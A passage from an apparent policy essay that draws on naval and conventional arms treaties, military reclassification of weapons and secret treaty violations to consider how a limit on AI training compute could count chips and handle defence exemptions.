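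The other body was the Privy Council, which had to approve treaties. Hamaguchi prevailed there with the backing of Prince Saionji, the last of the elder statesmen, and of public opinion. TIME reported that a crowd of 15,000 cheered Wakatsuki Reijirō, the chief delegate, when he landed at Kobe after the conference. Japan ratified the treaty at the beginning of October, and it entered into force on the 27th.

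As in the American Senate, money was part of the settlement. The cabinet had promised a supplementary naval budget to make good the treaty's "defects", "economic and other circumstances permitting". *Katō's final years* reports that the navy asked for 500 million yen, the government wanted to cut about 125 million from that, and the navy refused to go below 378 million. They compromised only after the quarrel had become public. The promise did not win over Katō Kanji, whereas the American safeguards of 1963 won the Joint Chiefs' support for a treaty before the Senate voted. Because the promise was conditional, the cabinet could offer less once the treaty was safe, which the navy saw as a breach of faith.

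### From ratification to the notice of 1934

On 14 November 1930, less than three weeks after the treaty entered into force, a right-wing civilian shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station. He died of the wound the following August. In September 1931 the Japanese army began its conquest of Manchuria without the cabinet's approval. Inukai became prime minister that December, and on 15 May 1932 young naval officers murdered him. Asada connects the murder with the Washington treaty. The naval academy had cut its intake in 1922 to less than a fifth of the previous year's, and three of the officers involved came from the classes most affected by the cuts.

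The next two prime ministers, Admirals Saitō Makoto and Okada Keisuke, had both supported the London treaty. But Ōsumi, who had blocked the compromise at Geneva, was now navy minister. He forced Yamanashi, Sakonji, Hori and other officers of the treaty faction into early retirement. New regulations in 1933 also gave the General Staff the leading role in deciding the size of the fleet, the reverse of what Katō Tomosaburō had planned.

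According to the United Press Association's *Naval Policy*, a conference of naval leaders in July 1934 approved Ōsumi's policy of abolishing the ratios, for presentation to the cabinet. The Privy Council approved the notice on 19 December, and naval authorities joyfully radioed the news to the commanders of squadrons and bases. The ambassador's note of explanation, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, records that the government had asked the other powers to give notice jointly with Japan, but all of them declined.

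Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty would end on 31 December 1936 if any party gave notice at least two years before then. Otherwise it would last until two years after a party gave notice. Japan therefore gave notice two days before the deadline for the earliest possible exit. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five. The London treaty's limits on tonnage were due to expire on the same day without any notice, so the navy had only to prevent their renewal. If a treaty on AI training had a similar clause, a hostile general staff would know years in advance when it needed to have the government on its side.

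Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, regretted the notice but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan left the second London conference in January 1936, but it used the procedures of the 1930 treaty for the rest of that year. When Britain invoked a clause to keep five old cruisers, Japan announced under the same clause that it would keep one of its own, the *Tsushima*.

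### Lawful pressure and crime

Most of what the fleet faction did was lawful. The chief of staff was entitled to report to the emperor, the Supreme Military Council to give its opinion, and the minister to retire admirals. But some of the faction's conduct was insubordinate or underhand. In 1930 naval advisers in London sent dissenting telegrams to Tokyo without telling Wakatsuki. When he switched to a confidential diplomatic channel to keep his messages from them, the navy's codebreakers read the messages anyway. Junior officers plotted to storm Takarabe's hotel suite and gave a civilian member of the delegation a bloody nose.

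Serving naval officers committed the gravest crime, the murder of Inukai. There appears to be no evidence that the General Staff ordered it, or that naval officers directed the man who shot Hamaguchi. The violence still put pressure on people making lawful decisions. Tokyo's police chief later told Yamanashi he was lucky to be alive.

Japan's 1934 notice terminating the Washington Naval Treaty was a lawful act of its government. The Privy Council approved it, and it followed the treaty's termination clause, so the other parties had no legal ground to object. If the navy had secretly started building forbidden battleships that year, Japan would have been in breach, whoever gave the order.

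### Why the limits collapsed

Economic depression is the least convincing explanation. The treaties saved Japan money, which was one of Hamaguchi's reasons for wanting them. Two days before Japan gave notice, Grew calculated in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934) that the army and navy were taking about 47 per cent of the national budget and that the national debt nearly equalled a year's national income. He could not see how Japan could afford to match the American fleet, and guessed that it would eventually seek a compromise. The depression did weaken the party governments that had supported the limits and made the promised naval budget harder to pay for.

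The Manchurian crisis matters more because it made a war with the United States more likely and showed officers that they could act without the cabinet and win public approval. The Dutch minister in Tokyo, General Pabst, told Grew in confidence that the navy wanted to emulate the army to avoid losing standing with the public. But the Supreme Military Council had declared against renewing the London treaty fourteen months before the army moved in Manchuria, so the crisis cannot be the origin of the navy's aim. It does help to explain why so few people resisted that aim.

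Dissatisfaction with the ratio explains the aim, but a better ratio might not have satisfied the navy for long. By November 1934 Japan was asking for a common upper limit for all navies, according to the Press Association's *No Ratios*, and Katō Kanji had claimed a right to equality since 1921. The size of the actual fleets also mattered. By his figures, Japan already had 74 per cent of American strength in the classes the London conference discussed, and over 80 per cent in heavy cruisers, because the United States had built so little. The lower ratio would hurt Japan mainly if the Americans built up to their limits, which Congress authorised in March 1934.

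Buckley (1994), in *The Icarus Factor*, puts much of the blame on the American preference for ratios without a political settlement in Asia, and observes that by the 1936 conference only the United States still wanted the ratios. The fleet faction had considered such a settlement. In March 1930 a Japanese newspaper reported that Katō Kanji had suggested a political treaty covering the Pacific and relations over China, according to Castle, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*. Kawada (2004), in *Hamaguchi Osachi and the London Naval Treaty of 1930*, argues that Hamaguchi and Katō were divided over policy towards America and China as well as over budgets and ships. But Katō would presumably have wanted more freedom to act in China, and Washington was unlikely to grant it.

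Military autonomy is the strongest explanation for the change between 1930 and 1934, though the General Staff had the same access to the emperor in 1930, when Hamaguchi overruled it. Kawada concludes that party-led government was working then, even with the army, the navy and the Privy Council inside it. By 1934 two prime ministers had been shot, the Navy Ministry had lost its most capable supporters of naval limits, and the staff had gained new powers. In September the foreign minister, Hirota Kōki, sent word to Grew that he could do nothing until the Navy Ministry had formed its plans, and that Saionji had chosen Okada as prime minister in the hope of making the next naval conference a success. Okada's government gave notice three months later.

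Hirota's evidence is hard to interpret, though. He told the Diet early in 1934 that he doubted whether limiting navies by ratio was rational, and *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* reports that in September he told an American diplomat that the Washington treaty should be allowed to expire. He may have been convinced, or he may have adopted the navy's position because he could not change it.

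Some senior officers still hoped to save some limits. In June 1935 Admiral Kobayashi Seizō told the American naval attaché that Japan could not compete with the United States in a building race and did not wish to. According to Grew, Kobayashi suggested putting off serious negotiations for a year or two, and the attaché believed that he and other moderates hoped to win over the younger officers in the meantime. But Japan had given notice six months earlier, and without a new treaty the limits would end in another eighteen months.

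## Moving weapons or computers into exempt categories

Japan's admirals ended the naval limits openly, by persuading their government to give notice of withdrawal. A general staff that cannot persuade its government to leave a treaty may instead try moving weapons into units it says are exempt. The Soviet command tried this in 1990 with 3,738 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns, and had to back down seven months later. A state could do the same with an AI data centre by transferring it to a defence agency. The two main European legal texts on AI already exclude defence.

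### What the conventional forces treaty counted

Twenty-two states, all members of NATO or the Warsaw Pact, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in Paris on 19 November 1990. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 artillery pieces between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and also limited combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Soviet Union could keep 13,150 of the tanks. States had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to complete the reductions.

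Under Article III, every weapon of these types in the area counts unless it falls under one of seven exceptions. Six cover weapons that are still in the factory, are used only for research, belong to a historical collection, await disposal, await export, or cross the area within seven days. The seventh covers armoured vehicles and some helicopters that belong to internal security forces. *Article III*, an official American commentary archived by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, explains how the negotiators guarded these exceptions against abuse. A state has to apply them in line with its "normal practices", so one that had kept about 50 tanks for research for years could not suddenly claim the exception for 500. Tanks and artillery count even if an interior ministry owns them, and so do its infantry fighting vehicles above the first 1,000.

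### Three divisions join the navy

On 18 November, the day before the signing, officials exchanged books of military data in Vienna. The Soviet books showed that the high command had reassigned three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and had created coastal defence forces, a new kind of naval unit. Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval units, so its ceilings and inspections did not apply to those units' weapons.

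| Type | Naval infantry | Coastal defence | Together | Declared Soviet holdings | Disputed weapons as a percentage of declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 813 | 933 | 20,694 | 4.5% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 753 | 972 | 1,725 | 29,348 | 5.9% |
| Artillery pieces | 234 | 846 | 1,080 | 13,828 | 7.8% |
| All three | 1,107 | 2,631 | 3,738 | 63,870 | 5.9% |

The declared holdings exclude the disputed weapons, so the percentages compare two separate groups. Most of the three divisions' tanks were probably among the 813 in coastal defence, because a Soviet motor rifle division normally had around 200 tanks. The history instead attributes the naval infantry's weapons to the three divisions.

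Moscow also left out 1,701 armoured personnel carriers in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles, saying that the carriers served internal security. It did not explain why it omitted 18 light armoured vehicles in civil defence.

Sources give different totals for the disputed equipment because they count different things. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger*, from February 1991, gives 3,000, apparently a round figure for the three divisions. All the naval infantry and coastal defence equipment comes to 3,738. Adding the rocket forces and civil defence makes 5,457, which the official American analysis, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, gives as "almost 5,500". The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East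 of the Urals* puts the total at 6,289 when the treaty was signed. At that time Moscow was also excluding the weapons of DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society, and the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces, which presumably explains the difference. It accepted in February 1991 that these counted.

### The larger movement east of the Urals

Many more Soviet weapons had already dropped out of the count. In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 141,780 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces in what became the treaty area, and by November 1990 it declared 63,870, according to figures reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The difference is 77,910, though the printed table gives 76,910 because of a subtraction error. At least 57,000 of these weapons went to bases and depots outside the area, according to another document in the FAS archive. The Soviet government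 said it had destroyed or exported another 10,900 and converted 8,900 armoured carriers into vehicles that the treaty did not limit, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, also held by FAS.

These moves were legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, had described them in a letter to the American Secretary of State, James Baker, five weeks before the signing. But American officials at first suspected that Moscow was hiding between 20,000 and 40,000 weapons. In January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000, and the discrepancy stopped mattering for ratification. The moves also meant fewer inspections, because the number of Soviet units and sites open to routine visits fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

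The weapons sent east outnumbered those in the naval and coastal units by about fifteen to one, yet the naval dispute stopped the treaty. Tanks reassigned to the navy could stay where they were, whereas those moved beyond the Urals were at least a long train journey from Germany. If the other states had accepted the reassignment, the Soviet staff could have done the same with any division it wanted to keep, and so could every other army.

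In June 1991 Moscow promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals by the end of 1995, and to leave enough evidence in the open for satellites to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Letter of Transmittal* classes this promise as a political commitment. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general told the other states that his country could not afford to meet it, and in 1996 they accepted a new deadline of 2000.

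### The argument about navies

The Soviet staff's case was that the United States had kept navies out of the talks. When Moscow asked for limits on NATO's carrier aircraft, the alliance refused because agreeing would have implied a commitment to naval arms control, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, another part of the Senate report. A State Department expert told the Los Angeles Times that the General Staff wanted to remind Washington that the treaty excluded navies "as we demanded", and to have them covered next time. He added that the Soviet military had lost the Warsaw Pact as a buffer and wanted to keep as many weapons in Europe as it could. Pentagon officials called the move "plain old chiseling".

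Soviet generals could fairly complain that the treaty cut the forces in which their country was strongest and left American carriers alone, but this was a weak argument about what the treaty meant. Under Article III, whether a weapon counts depends on its type and location. The article mentions the organisation that holds the weapon only in the exception for internal security. When the negotiators wanted to leave out naval equipment, they wrote a separate declaration, as they did for land-based naval combat aircraft but not for naval tanks. That declaration let each alliance keep 430 of these aircraft outside the limits, with no more than 400 for any one country. The cap was meant to stop the Soviet Union from reclassifying air force planes as naval ones.

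The mandate for the talks covered ground and air forces, which gave the Soviet position slightly more support. The American government read "ground forces" as all forces based on land, whatever their chain of command, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains. The other 20 signatories, including the Soviet Union's five Warsaw Pact allies, also rejected the Soviet position.

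### From Yazov's refusal to the June statements

Early in December 1990 the American negotiator, James Woolsey, flew to Moscow with a general representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They met the defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev. Shevardnadze was not there. Yazov refused to consider any change, saying the weapons might belong in a future treaty on navies but not in this one. According to the history kept by the Federation of American Scientists, Woolsey told him the United States would accept this "over my dead body". *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, by Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, instead attributes the phrase to Yazov, in a conversation with Moiseyev.

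On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted corrected data that still left out the naval, coastal, missile and civil defence weapons. The same day Baker said that President George H. W. Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. The other signatories also held off ratifying the treaty, which could not enter into force until all 22 had ratified it. Moscow offered not to use the manoeuvre again if the three divisions could remain naval infantry, but the West refused.

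In March the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, asked Baker to reconsider. Baker replied, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." A letter from Bush to the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and another appeal by Baker in April also had little effect.

Late in May Gorbachev sent Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, to Washington with new proposals. Lunev writes that Moiseyev had a direct order not to come home until he had resolved the problem. Whether or not the order was that blunt, sending him was shrewd, because his officers could hardly blame the diplomats for a concession he had made himself. Moiseyev proposed that the weapons stay with their naval and coastal units but count against the Soviet ceilings. Baker and Bessmertnykh reached a final agreement in Lisbon on 1 June.

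The Soviet delegation presented the result to a conference of all the signatories in Vienna on 14 June. The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) has four main terms:

- The naval infantry, the coastal defence forces and the rocket forces may not hold more of these weapons than they had in November 1990.
- The Soviet Union will reduce its forces by a further 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, to make up for those in the naval and coastal units.
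- Other states may request challenge inspections of those units.
- Unless the treaty papers provide otherwise, all weapons of the limited types based on land in the area count, "irrespective of assignment".

The Soviet Union had to eliminate half of its 933 extra tanks inside the treaty area. American lawyers pointed out that half was 466.5. The Soviet negotiators replied that destroying half a tank would be "absurd" and agreed to 467.

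The Soviet generals preserved some of their gains. Their naval units kept their weapons and avoided routine inspections. A state could also refuse a challenge inspection, though the Soviet negotiators conceded that systematic refusal would break the agreement. The rocket forces' carriers stayed outside the ceilings, which American experts accepted partly because they worried about the safety of Soviet nuclear materials if the country became unstable. The army also avoided scrapping 753 of the armoured vehicles, because it could convert them into a type that the treaty did not limit by removing the seats on one side and welding in ammunition racks.

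Neither side had to give up its interpretation of Article III. Moscow accepted the obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty", and the drafters coined the phrase "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid settling whether the treaty limited naval weapons. The other 21 states replied with identical statements. In its analysis, the Federation of American Scientists treats the exchange as a separate, legally binding agreement. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July.

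Lunev also claims that an American counterpart advised Moiseyev to hand the disputed divisions to the Interior Ministry, and that Russia later kept thousands of tanks and guns there, outside the limits. His account is hard to reconcile with the June statement, which left the units in the navy, or with Article III, under which tanks and artillery count toward the limits even when an interior ministry holds them. The internal security exception does cover personnel carriers, so an army looking for a loophole would do better to move those.

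### Which pressures worked

Refusing to ratify was probably the most effective pressure, because Moscow needed the treaty more than NATO did. Moscow was already committed to withdrawing its troops from Eastern Europe, while its neighbours' obligations, such as Germany's promised reduction of its armed forces to 370,000, would start only when the treaty took effect. A Soviet general had more reason to care about the size of the German army than about 933 tanks, though there is no direct evidence that this argument persuaded Moiseyev.

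Washington also linked the dispute to other negotiations. The State Department warned that NATO might stop the follow-on talks on troop numbers, and American officials feared that Congress would reject the strategic arms treaty (START) as well. Because the other Warsaw Pact members also objected, Moscow could not easily present the dispute as one between the alliances. Letters and personal appeals had failed in March and April, but the damage from delay kept growing. It fell on Gorbachev, and nothing suggests that any of this changed Yazov's mind.

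The Soviet collapse did not produce the settlement, because Yazov was still minister when the June statement was made, two months before the failed coup of August 1991 and six months before the state dissolved. Gorbachev's weakness may have helped, since he was losing power to Boris Yeltsin and the republics that spring and was in a poor position to quarrel with the West. The collapse had more effect on what followed. Yazov joined the coup and lost his post when it failed, and the Senate committee expected Soviet ratification to be easier without the conservatives who had opposed the treaty. It is therefore impossible to know whether his staff would have carried out the June promises for 40 months. Russia, which inherited most of the obligations, left the treaty in 2023.

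### The defence exclusions in European law on AI

No comparable dispute has arisen over AI in Europe, because the main legal texts leave defence out from the start. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets rules for AI products, does not apply to AI systems insofar as anyone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3)). This holds "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The article also protects member states' powers over national security, and it excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for the same purposes.

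The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. The member states' governments added defence and national security in their joint position of December 2022, and France was reportedly among the keenest. They relied on the EU's founding treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military uses, the act's preamble adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The exemption applies regardless of the type of entity, so a contractor working for a ministry gets the same exemption as the ministry. This wording probably responds to a 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that EU privacy law still applied to telecommunications companies when a state made them keep data for national security.

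The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, opened its convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) reads, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters had little choice, because the organisation's 1949 statute excludes defence from its work in almost the same words.

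Article 3(2) contains a more cautious exemption for national security. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions. The governments negotiated much of the text in private, so it is less clear who asked for this clause. It suited the European governments that wanted a similar exclusion in the AI Act, and probably the United States, which took part as an observer.

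The AI Act's military exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the act can cover some uses of a system and not others. According to the act's preamble, a company that sells an AI system to both hospitals and a defence ministry must comply with the act because of the hospitals, but the ministry's use of it for defence is exempt. A version made only for the ministry is also exempt. If the ministry then lends that version to the police, the act applies to their use, and they must ensure that the system complies. The exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, but the act sets separate duties for the general-purpose models on which such systems run, and the strictest of these are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It is uncertain which rules would apply to a model that a company supplies only to a ministry.

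The Council of Europe's convention gives less guidance. Its phrase "relating to" is much looser than "exclusively for", and a hospital system that also schedules operations on wounded soldiers relates to national defence in some sense. Each government would make the first decision on whether such a system is exempt. Neither text limits data centres or how much computing a company uses, so a company could train a model for hospitals and another for the defence ministry on the same chips.

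The military exemptions in the AI Act and the convention are not evasion, because the Act regulates products, the convention protects rights, and no government offered to limit its armed forces in either. The danger is that negotiators of a limit on AI training would copy the wording because their defence ministries already accept it. The Soviet statement of 1991 and the AI Act both disregard who holds the equipment, but the statement brought the navy's tanks under the ceilings, while the Act extends the military exemption to private companies.

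### A cluster changes hands

Suppose two countries agree to limit training runs. They also agree to have no more than a million advanced AI chips each, so that neither can break out of the agreement quickly. One country is at the limit, with ten company-owned clusters of 100,000 chips each. Its government then buys one of the clusters for a defence agency, but the chips stay in the same building and the same engineers look after them. Whether the country can now add another 100,000 chips depends on whether the treaty counts those owned by defence agencies.

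If the agreement counts chips by owner and covers only civilian clusters, the country now declares 900,000. A company may then build a replacement cluster, which returns the declared total to a million and brings the real total to 1.1 million. After five such purchases and replacements, the country has 1.5 million chips and still declares a million. One transferred cluster is as large as the reserve of chips that the Joint Chiefs might demand as a safeguard, so it too could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Ownership is easy to check in public records, but a government can change it with a signature. The Soviet staff's argument about the navy also relied, in essence, on counting by owner.

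Counting by purpose would exempt clusters that serve defence. Suppose the agency uses the cluster 70 per cent of the time and rents it to the weather service for the rest. All 100,000 chips would count if the treaty used the AI Act's word "exclusively", none if it used "relating to", and 30,000 if it divided them by hours. To check any of these counts, inspectors would have to know what each program was for, and a defence agency is unlikely to show them. The purpose can also change after the work is done. An agency might train a logistics model on exempt chips and give it to the transport ministry a month later. The AI Act's duties would apply once the civilian use began, but a limit on training cannot undo a run that has already taken place.

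A count based on physical capacity would include every chip above a certain speed, regardless of its owner or use. The purchase would then not change the count, and the country would have to shut down 100,000 chips before it could build another cluster. The conventional forces treaty counted tanks this way. Under the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists archive, a tracked armoured fighting vehicle is a battle tank if it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can rotate 360 degrees.

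| Counting rule | Chips counted after the purchase | Chips the country can then have | What inspectors need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner, civilian only | 900,000 | 1,100,000 | Who owns each cluster |
| By purpose, exempt if "exclusively" for defence | 1,000,000 while the weather service rents time, otherwise 900,000 | 1,000,000 or 1,100,000 | What every program is for |
| By purpose, exempt if "relating to" defence | 900,000 | 1,100,000 | Whether any work concerns defence |
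| By physical capacity | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | How many chips there are and how fast they run |

Physical counting is the best of these rules for a training limit, but it has weaknesses. Manufacturers can design around a threshold, as the Soviet army did with its ammunition racks, and 200,000 chips at half speed can do much the same work as 100,000 at full speed. Negotiators could reduce this problem by limiting total operations per second instead of the number of chips. Location is a harder problem, because a cluster in a country outside the treaty can train a model for a ministry at home almost as well as one next door, whereas a tank beyond the Urals was less useful in a European war. The parties would therefore have to count capacity that their governments and companies own or rent abroad. Counting declared chips also does not reveal undeclared clusters, so the parties would need other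 methods to detect them.

Defence ministries would resist a physical count because it reveals how much computing they have. Negotiators could offer them either of two arrangements modelled on the 1991 settlement. A defence cluster could count against the national total but be open only to challenge inspections, like the naval infantry. Or each country could have a small exemption with a fixed cap, like the one for naval aircraft. With 50,000 exempt chips, half as many as in one cluster, a country could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. That is a serious loophole, but the other side would know its size and could plan for it.

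A "normal practices" test would also help. If an army had 20,000 chips before the treaty and declared 120,000 a year later, it would have to explain the increase. The baseline should be the number of chips it held when talks began, not when the treaty was signed. Otherwise the armed forces would have a reason to buy chips during the negotiations, much as the Soviet command sent its weapons east before signature.

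The timing of the first declarations may matter as much as the counting rule. The states had to exchange data when they signed in 1990, so the other states learned of the Soviet interpretation while they could still refuse to ratify. If they had learned of it only after the treaty took effect, they would have had to either tolerate the naval divisions or endanger an agreement that required the Soviet Union to remove almost 23,500 more weapons. A treaty on AI chips could require each defence ministry to declare its clusters, including any it considers exempt, before legislatures vote on ratification.

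## Secret violation and hidden training runs

A defence ministry that has to declare its computers can leave some off the list. The state's diplomats can then keep assuring other governments that it complies, and may believe this themselves. The state is responsible for the hidden computers no matter who ordered them hidden, but that helps the other parties only once they find out.

The armed forces are well placed to keep a violation secret because they already have guarded sites, classified budgets and security clearances. The people running the programme decide whom to tell, and may keep it from a foreign minister who would have to lie about it or a president who might stop it. But a president may also have ordered the violation. The cases below include both kinds, and the last was not hidden from the other side.

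| Case | Who authorised it | Did political leaders approve? | How it came out | What became of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons after 1972 | Party leadership and General Staff | Yes | A defector in 1989, an official admission in 1992 | Still in force |
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | Military planners and the leadership | Yes | American satellites in 1983, an official admission in 1989 | Lasted until 2002 |
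| Toxins kept by the CIA, 1970–75 | Nobody senior, as far as hearings established | No | The agency's own search | The president's order stood |
| German rearmament, 1920s to 1935 | Army command, later the cabinet | Some at first, the cabinet from 1928 | The press and a speech in parliament in 1926 | Hitler repudiated it in 1935 |
| American submarine warfare, 1941 | Admiral Harold Stark | No record that they did beforehand | Open | Survives on paper |

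### Soviet germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons and toxins, but it provides for no routine inspections. When the Soviet Union signed it that April, it had already decided to expand its programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering mattered for defence, and General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme within the General Staff. After the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, approved the expansion, a top-secret edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian.

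Zilinskas infers that the Politburo let the General Staff decide about weapons, since Brezhnev usually left such matters to the military. The documents are still classified, so this is an informed guess, but the army had the leadership's backing either way.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had its own clearance, at a higher level than the one for nuclear weapons, because it was about to become illegal. Even so, it was enormous. *Biohazard*, by Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988, describes more than forty sites and lists the defence, agriculture and health ministries, the Academy of Sciences, the party's Central Committee and the KGB among the participants. The KGB told the scientists that the United States was secretly doing the same, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence would have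 known this but may not have passed it on.

In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little proof until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published the internal papers that show how Moscow reacted. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Marshal Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said. The foreign ministry backed down the next day. Two Central Committee officials complained that the deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" such information.

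The British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a memorandum that Hoffman considers highly selective. It is unclear how much Gorbachev already knew. In August the foreign minister, Shevardnadze, told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." He was reading from talking points drafted in Zaikov's office, but Hoffman's documents show that he knew about the concealment. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop, but under Vladimir Putin Russian officials have gone back to calling it defensive.

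The convention survived the scandal, but this is little evidence of its strength, since it had already coexisted for almost twenty years with the world's largest germ weapons programme.

### A radar in Siberia and a German army in Russia

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early warning radars only on the edges of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inland could help direct defensive missiles. In 1983 American satellites photographed a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and said that the leadership had taken years to learn the whole truth. According to later Russian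 accounts, military planners chose the inland site because building in the far north would have been harder and more expensive, and the leadership of the time approved it. The Soviet Union dismantled the radar, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The building was too large to hide, so the Soviet government lied about its purpose. A ministry could do the same with a large data centre.

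Germany hid its forbidden weapons by developing them abroad. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and poison gas. During the 1920s the army command arranged to train pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and Zilinskas mentions joint exercises with chemical weapons at Tomka, on the Volga. Joseph Wirth, chancellor in 1921 and 1922, knew of the early contacts and helped pay for them, but other politicians knew much less. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed part of the arrangement, and Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, denounced it in parliament. The cabinet fell, but the training continued. In 1928 a new cabinet took responsibility for the army's secret armament plans, which had begun largely as the generals' own policy.

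Exposing Germany's violations did not save the Versailles limits, because the other parties did little in response. Allied inspectors left Germany in January 1927, weeks after Scheidemann's speech. Hitler openly repudiated the limits in March 1935.

### The toxins the CIA kept

Nixon extended his ban on biological weapons to toxins in February 1970 and ordered existing stocks destroyed. Five years later the CIA searched its storerooms and found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. The CIA is not an armed service, but its stock had been kept at Fort Detrick, the army's germ weapons laboratory.

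A Senate committee under Frank Church held hearings on the discovery, which are recorded in its *Intelligence Activities* (1976). Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, recalled giving an oral order to destroy the toxins, according to Time. Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge of them, moved them to a CIA storeroom in Washington and testified that he had never received the order. Helms also told the committee that the president's written order was too secret to show to the staff who dealt with biological agents. Gordon believed that the ban did not apply to the CIA and Helms believed that it did, according to WPA Film Library's *NPACT coverage of Church Committee Hearings* (1975).

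William Colby, the director in 1975, thought that the staff "simply couldn't bear to see the stuff destroyed". Producing the 11 grams of toxin had taken about half a tonne of shellfish, or roughly 100 pounds per gram. A Pentagon witness told the Church Committee that the army's own laboratories at Fort Detrick had received a written directive in January 1970 to list all their biological agents and munitions, and that later messages added toxins.

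Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of subordinates keeping a banned weapon without their leaders' approval, though Gordon may have misunderstood the order. Until the United States joined the Biological Weapons Convention in March 1975, keeping the weapon broke a presidential order but not a treaty. A written order and an inventory would probably have prevented this, but they would not have stopped Biopreparat, whose superiors wanted it to continue.

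### The submarine order of 7 December 1941

The London Naval Treaty's limits on tonnage lapsed in 1936, but its rule on submarines had no expiry date. Under that rule, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship without first bringing the passengers and crew to safety. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Joel Ira Holwitt's history of the decision (Texas A&M University Press, 2009) puts the time at 5:51 p.m. in Washington.

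Holwitt, a submarine officer, calls the policy "specifically and unambiguously illegal" (quoted in Navy Reads, 2016). According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, he argues convincingly that the policy was not simply a reaction to Pearl Harbor. Holwitt found no document showing that Stark or his planner, Kelly Turner, had discussed the order with the navy secretary or President Franklin Roosevelt, and HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* accepts this. But Stark met briefly with Roosevelt before issuing the order and may have mentioned it then, according to the Naval Submarine League. Roosevelt could easily have approved it that afternoon without anyone writing it down. Even if the admirals decided alone, Roosevelt accepted the result, since he let the campaign continue for the rest of his life.

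Holwitt's other claim is more doubtful. He concludes that Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the Asiatic Fleet, issued his own order hours before Stark did, which would mean that a fleet commander changed national policy by himself. HistoryNet's reviewer checked the message form and the fleet's war diary and found that Hart sent his order after Stark's arrived.

The rule on submarines still exists. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken it, but did not base his sentence on the violation, partly because the American navy had fought the same way from its first day in the war.

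### What the draft training agreement requires

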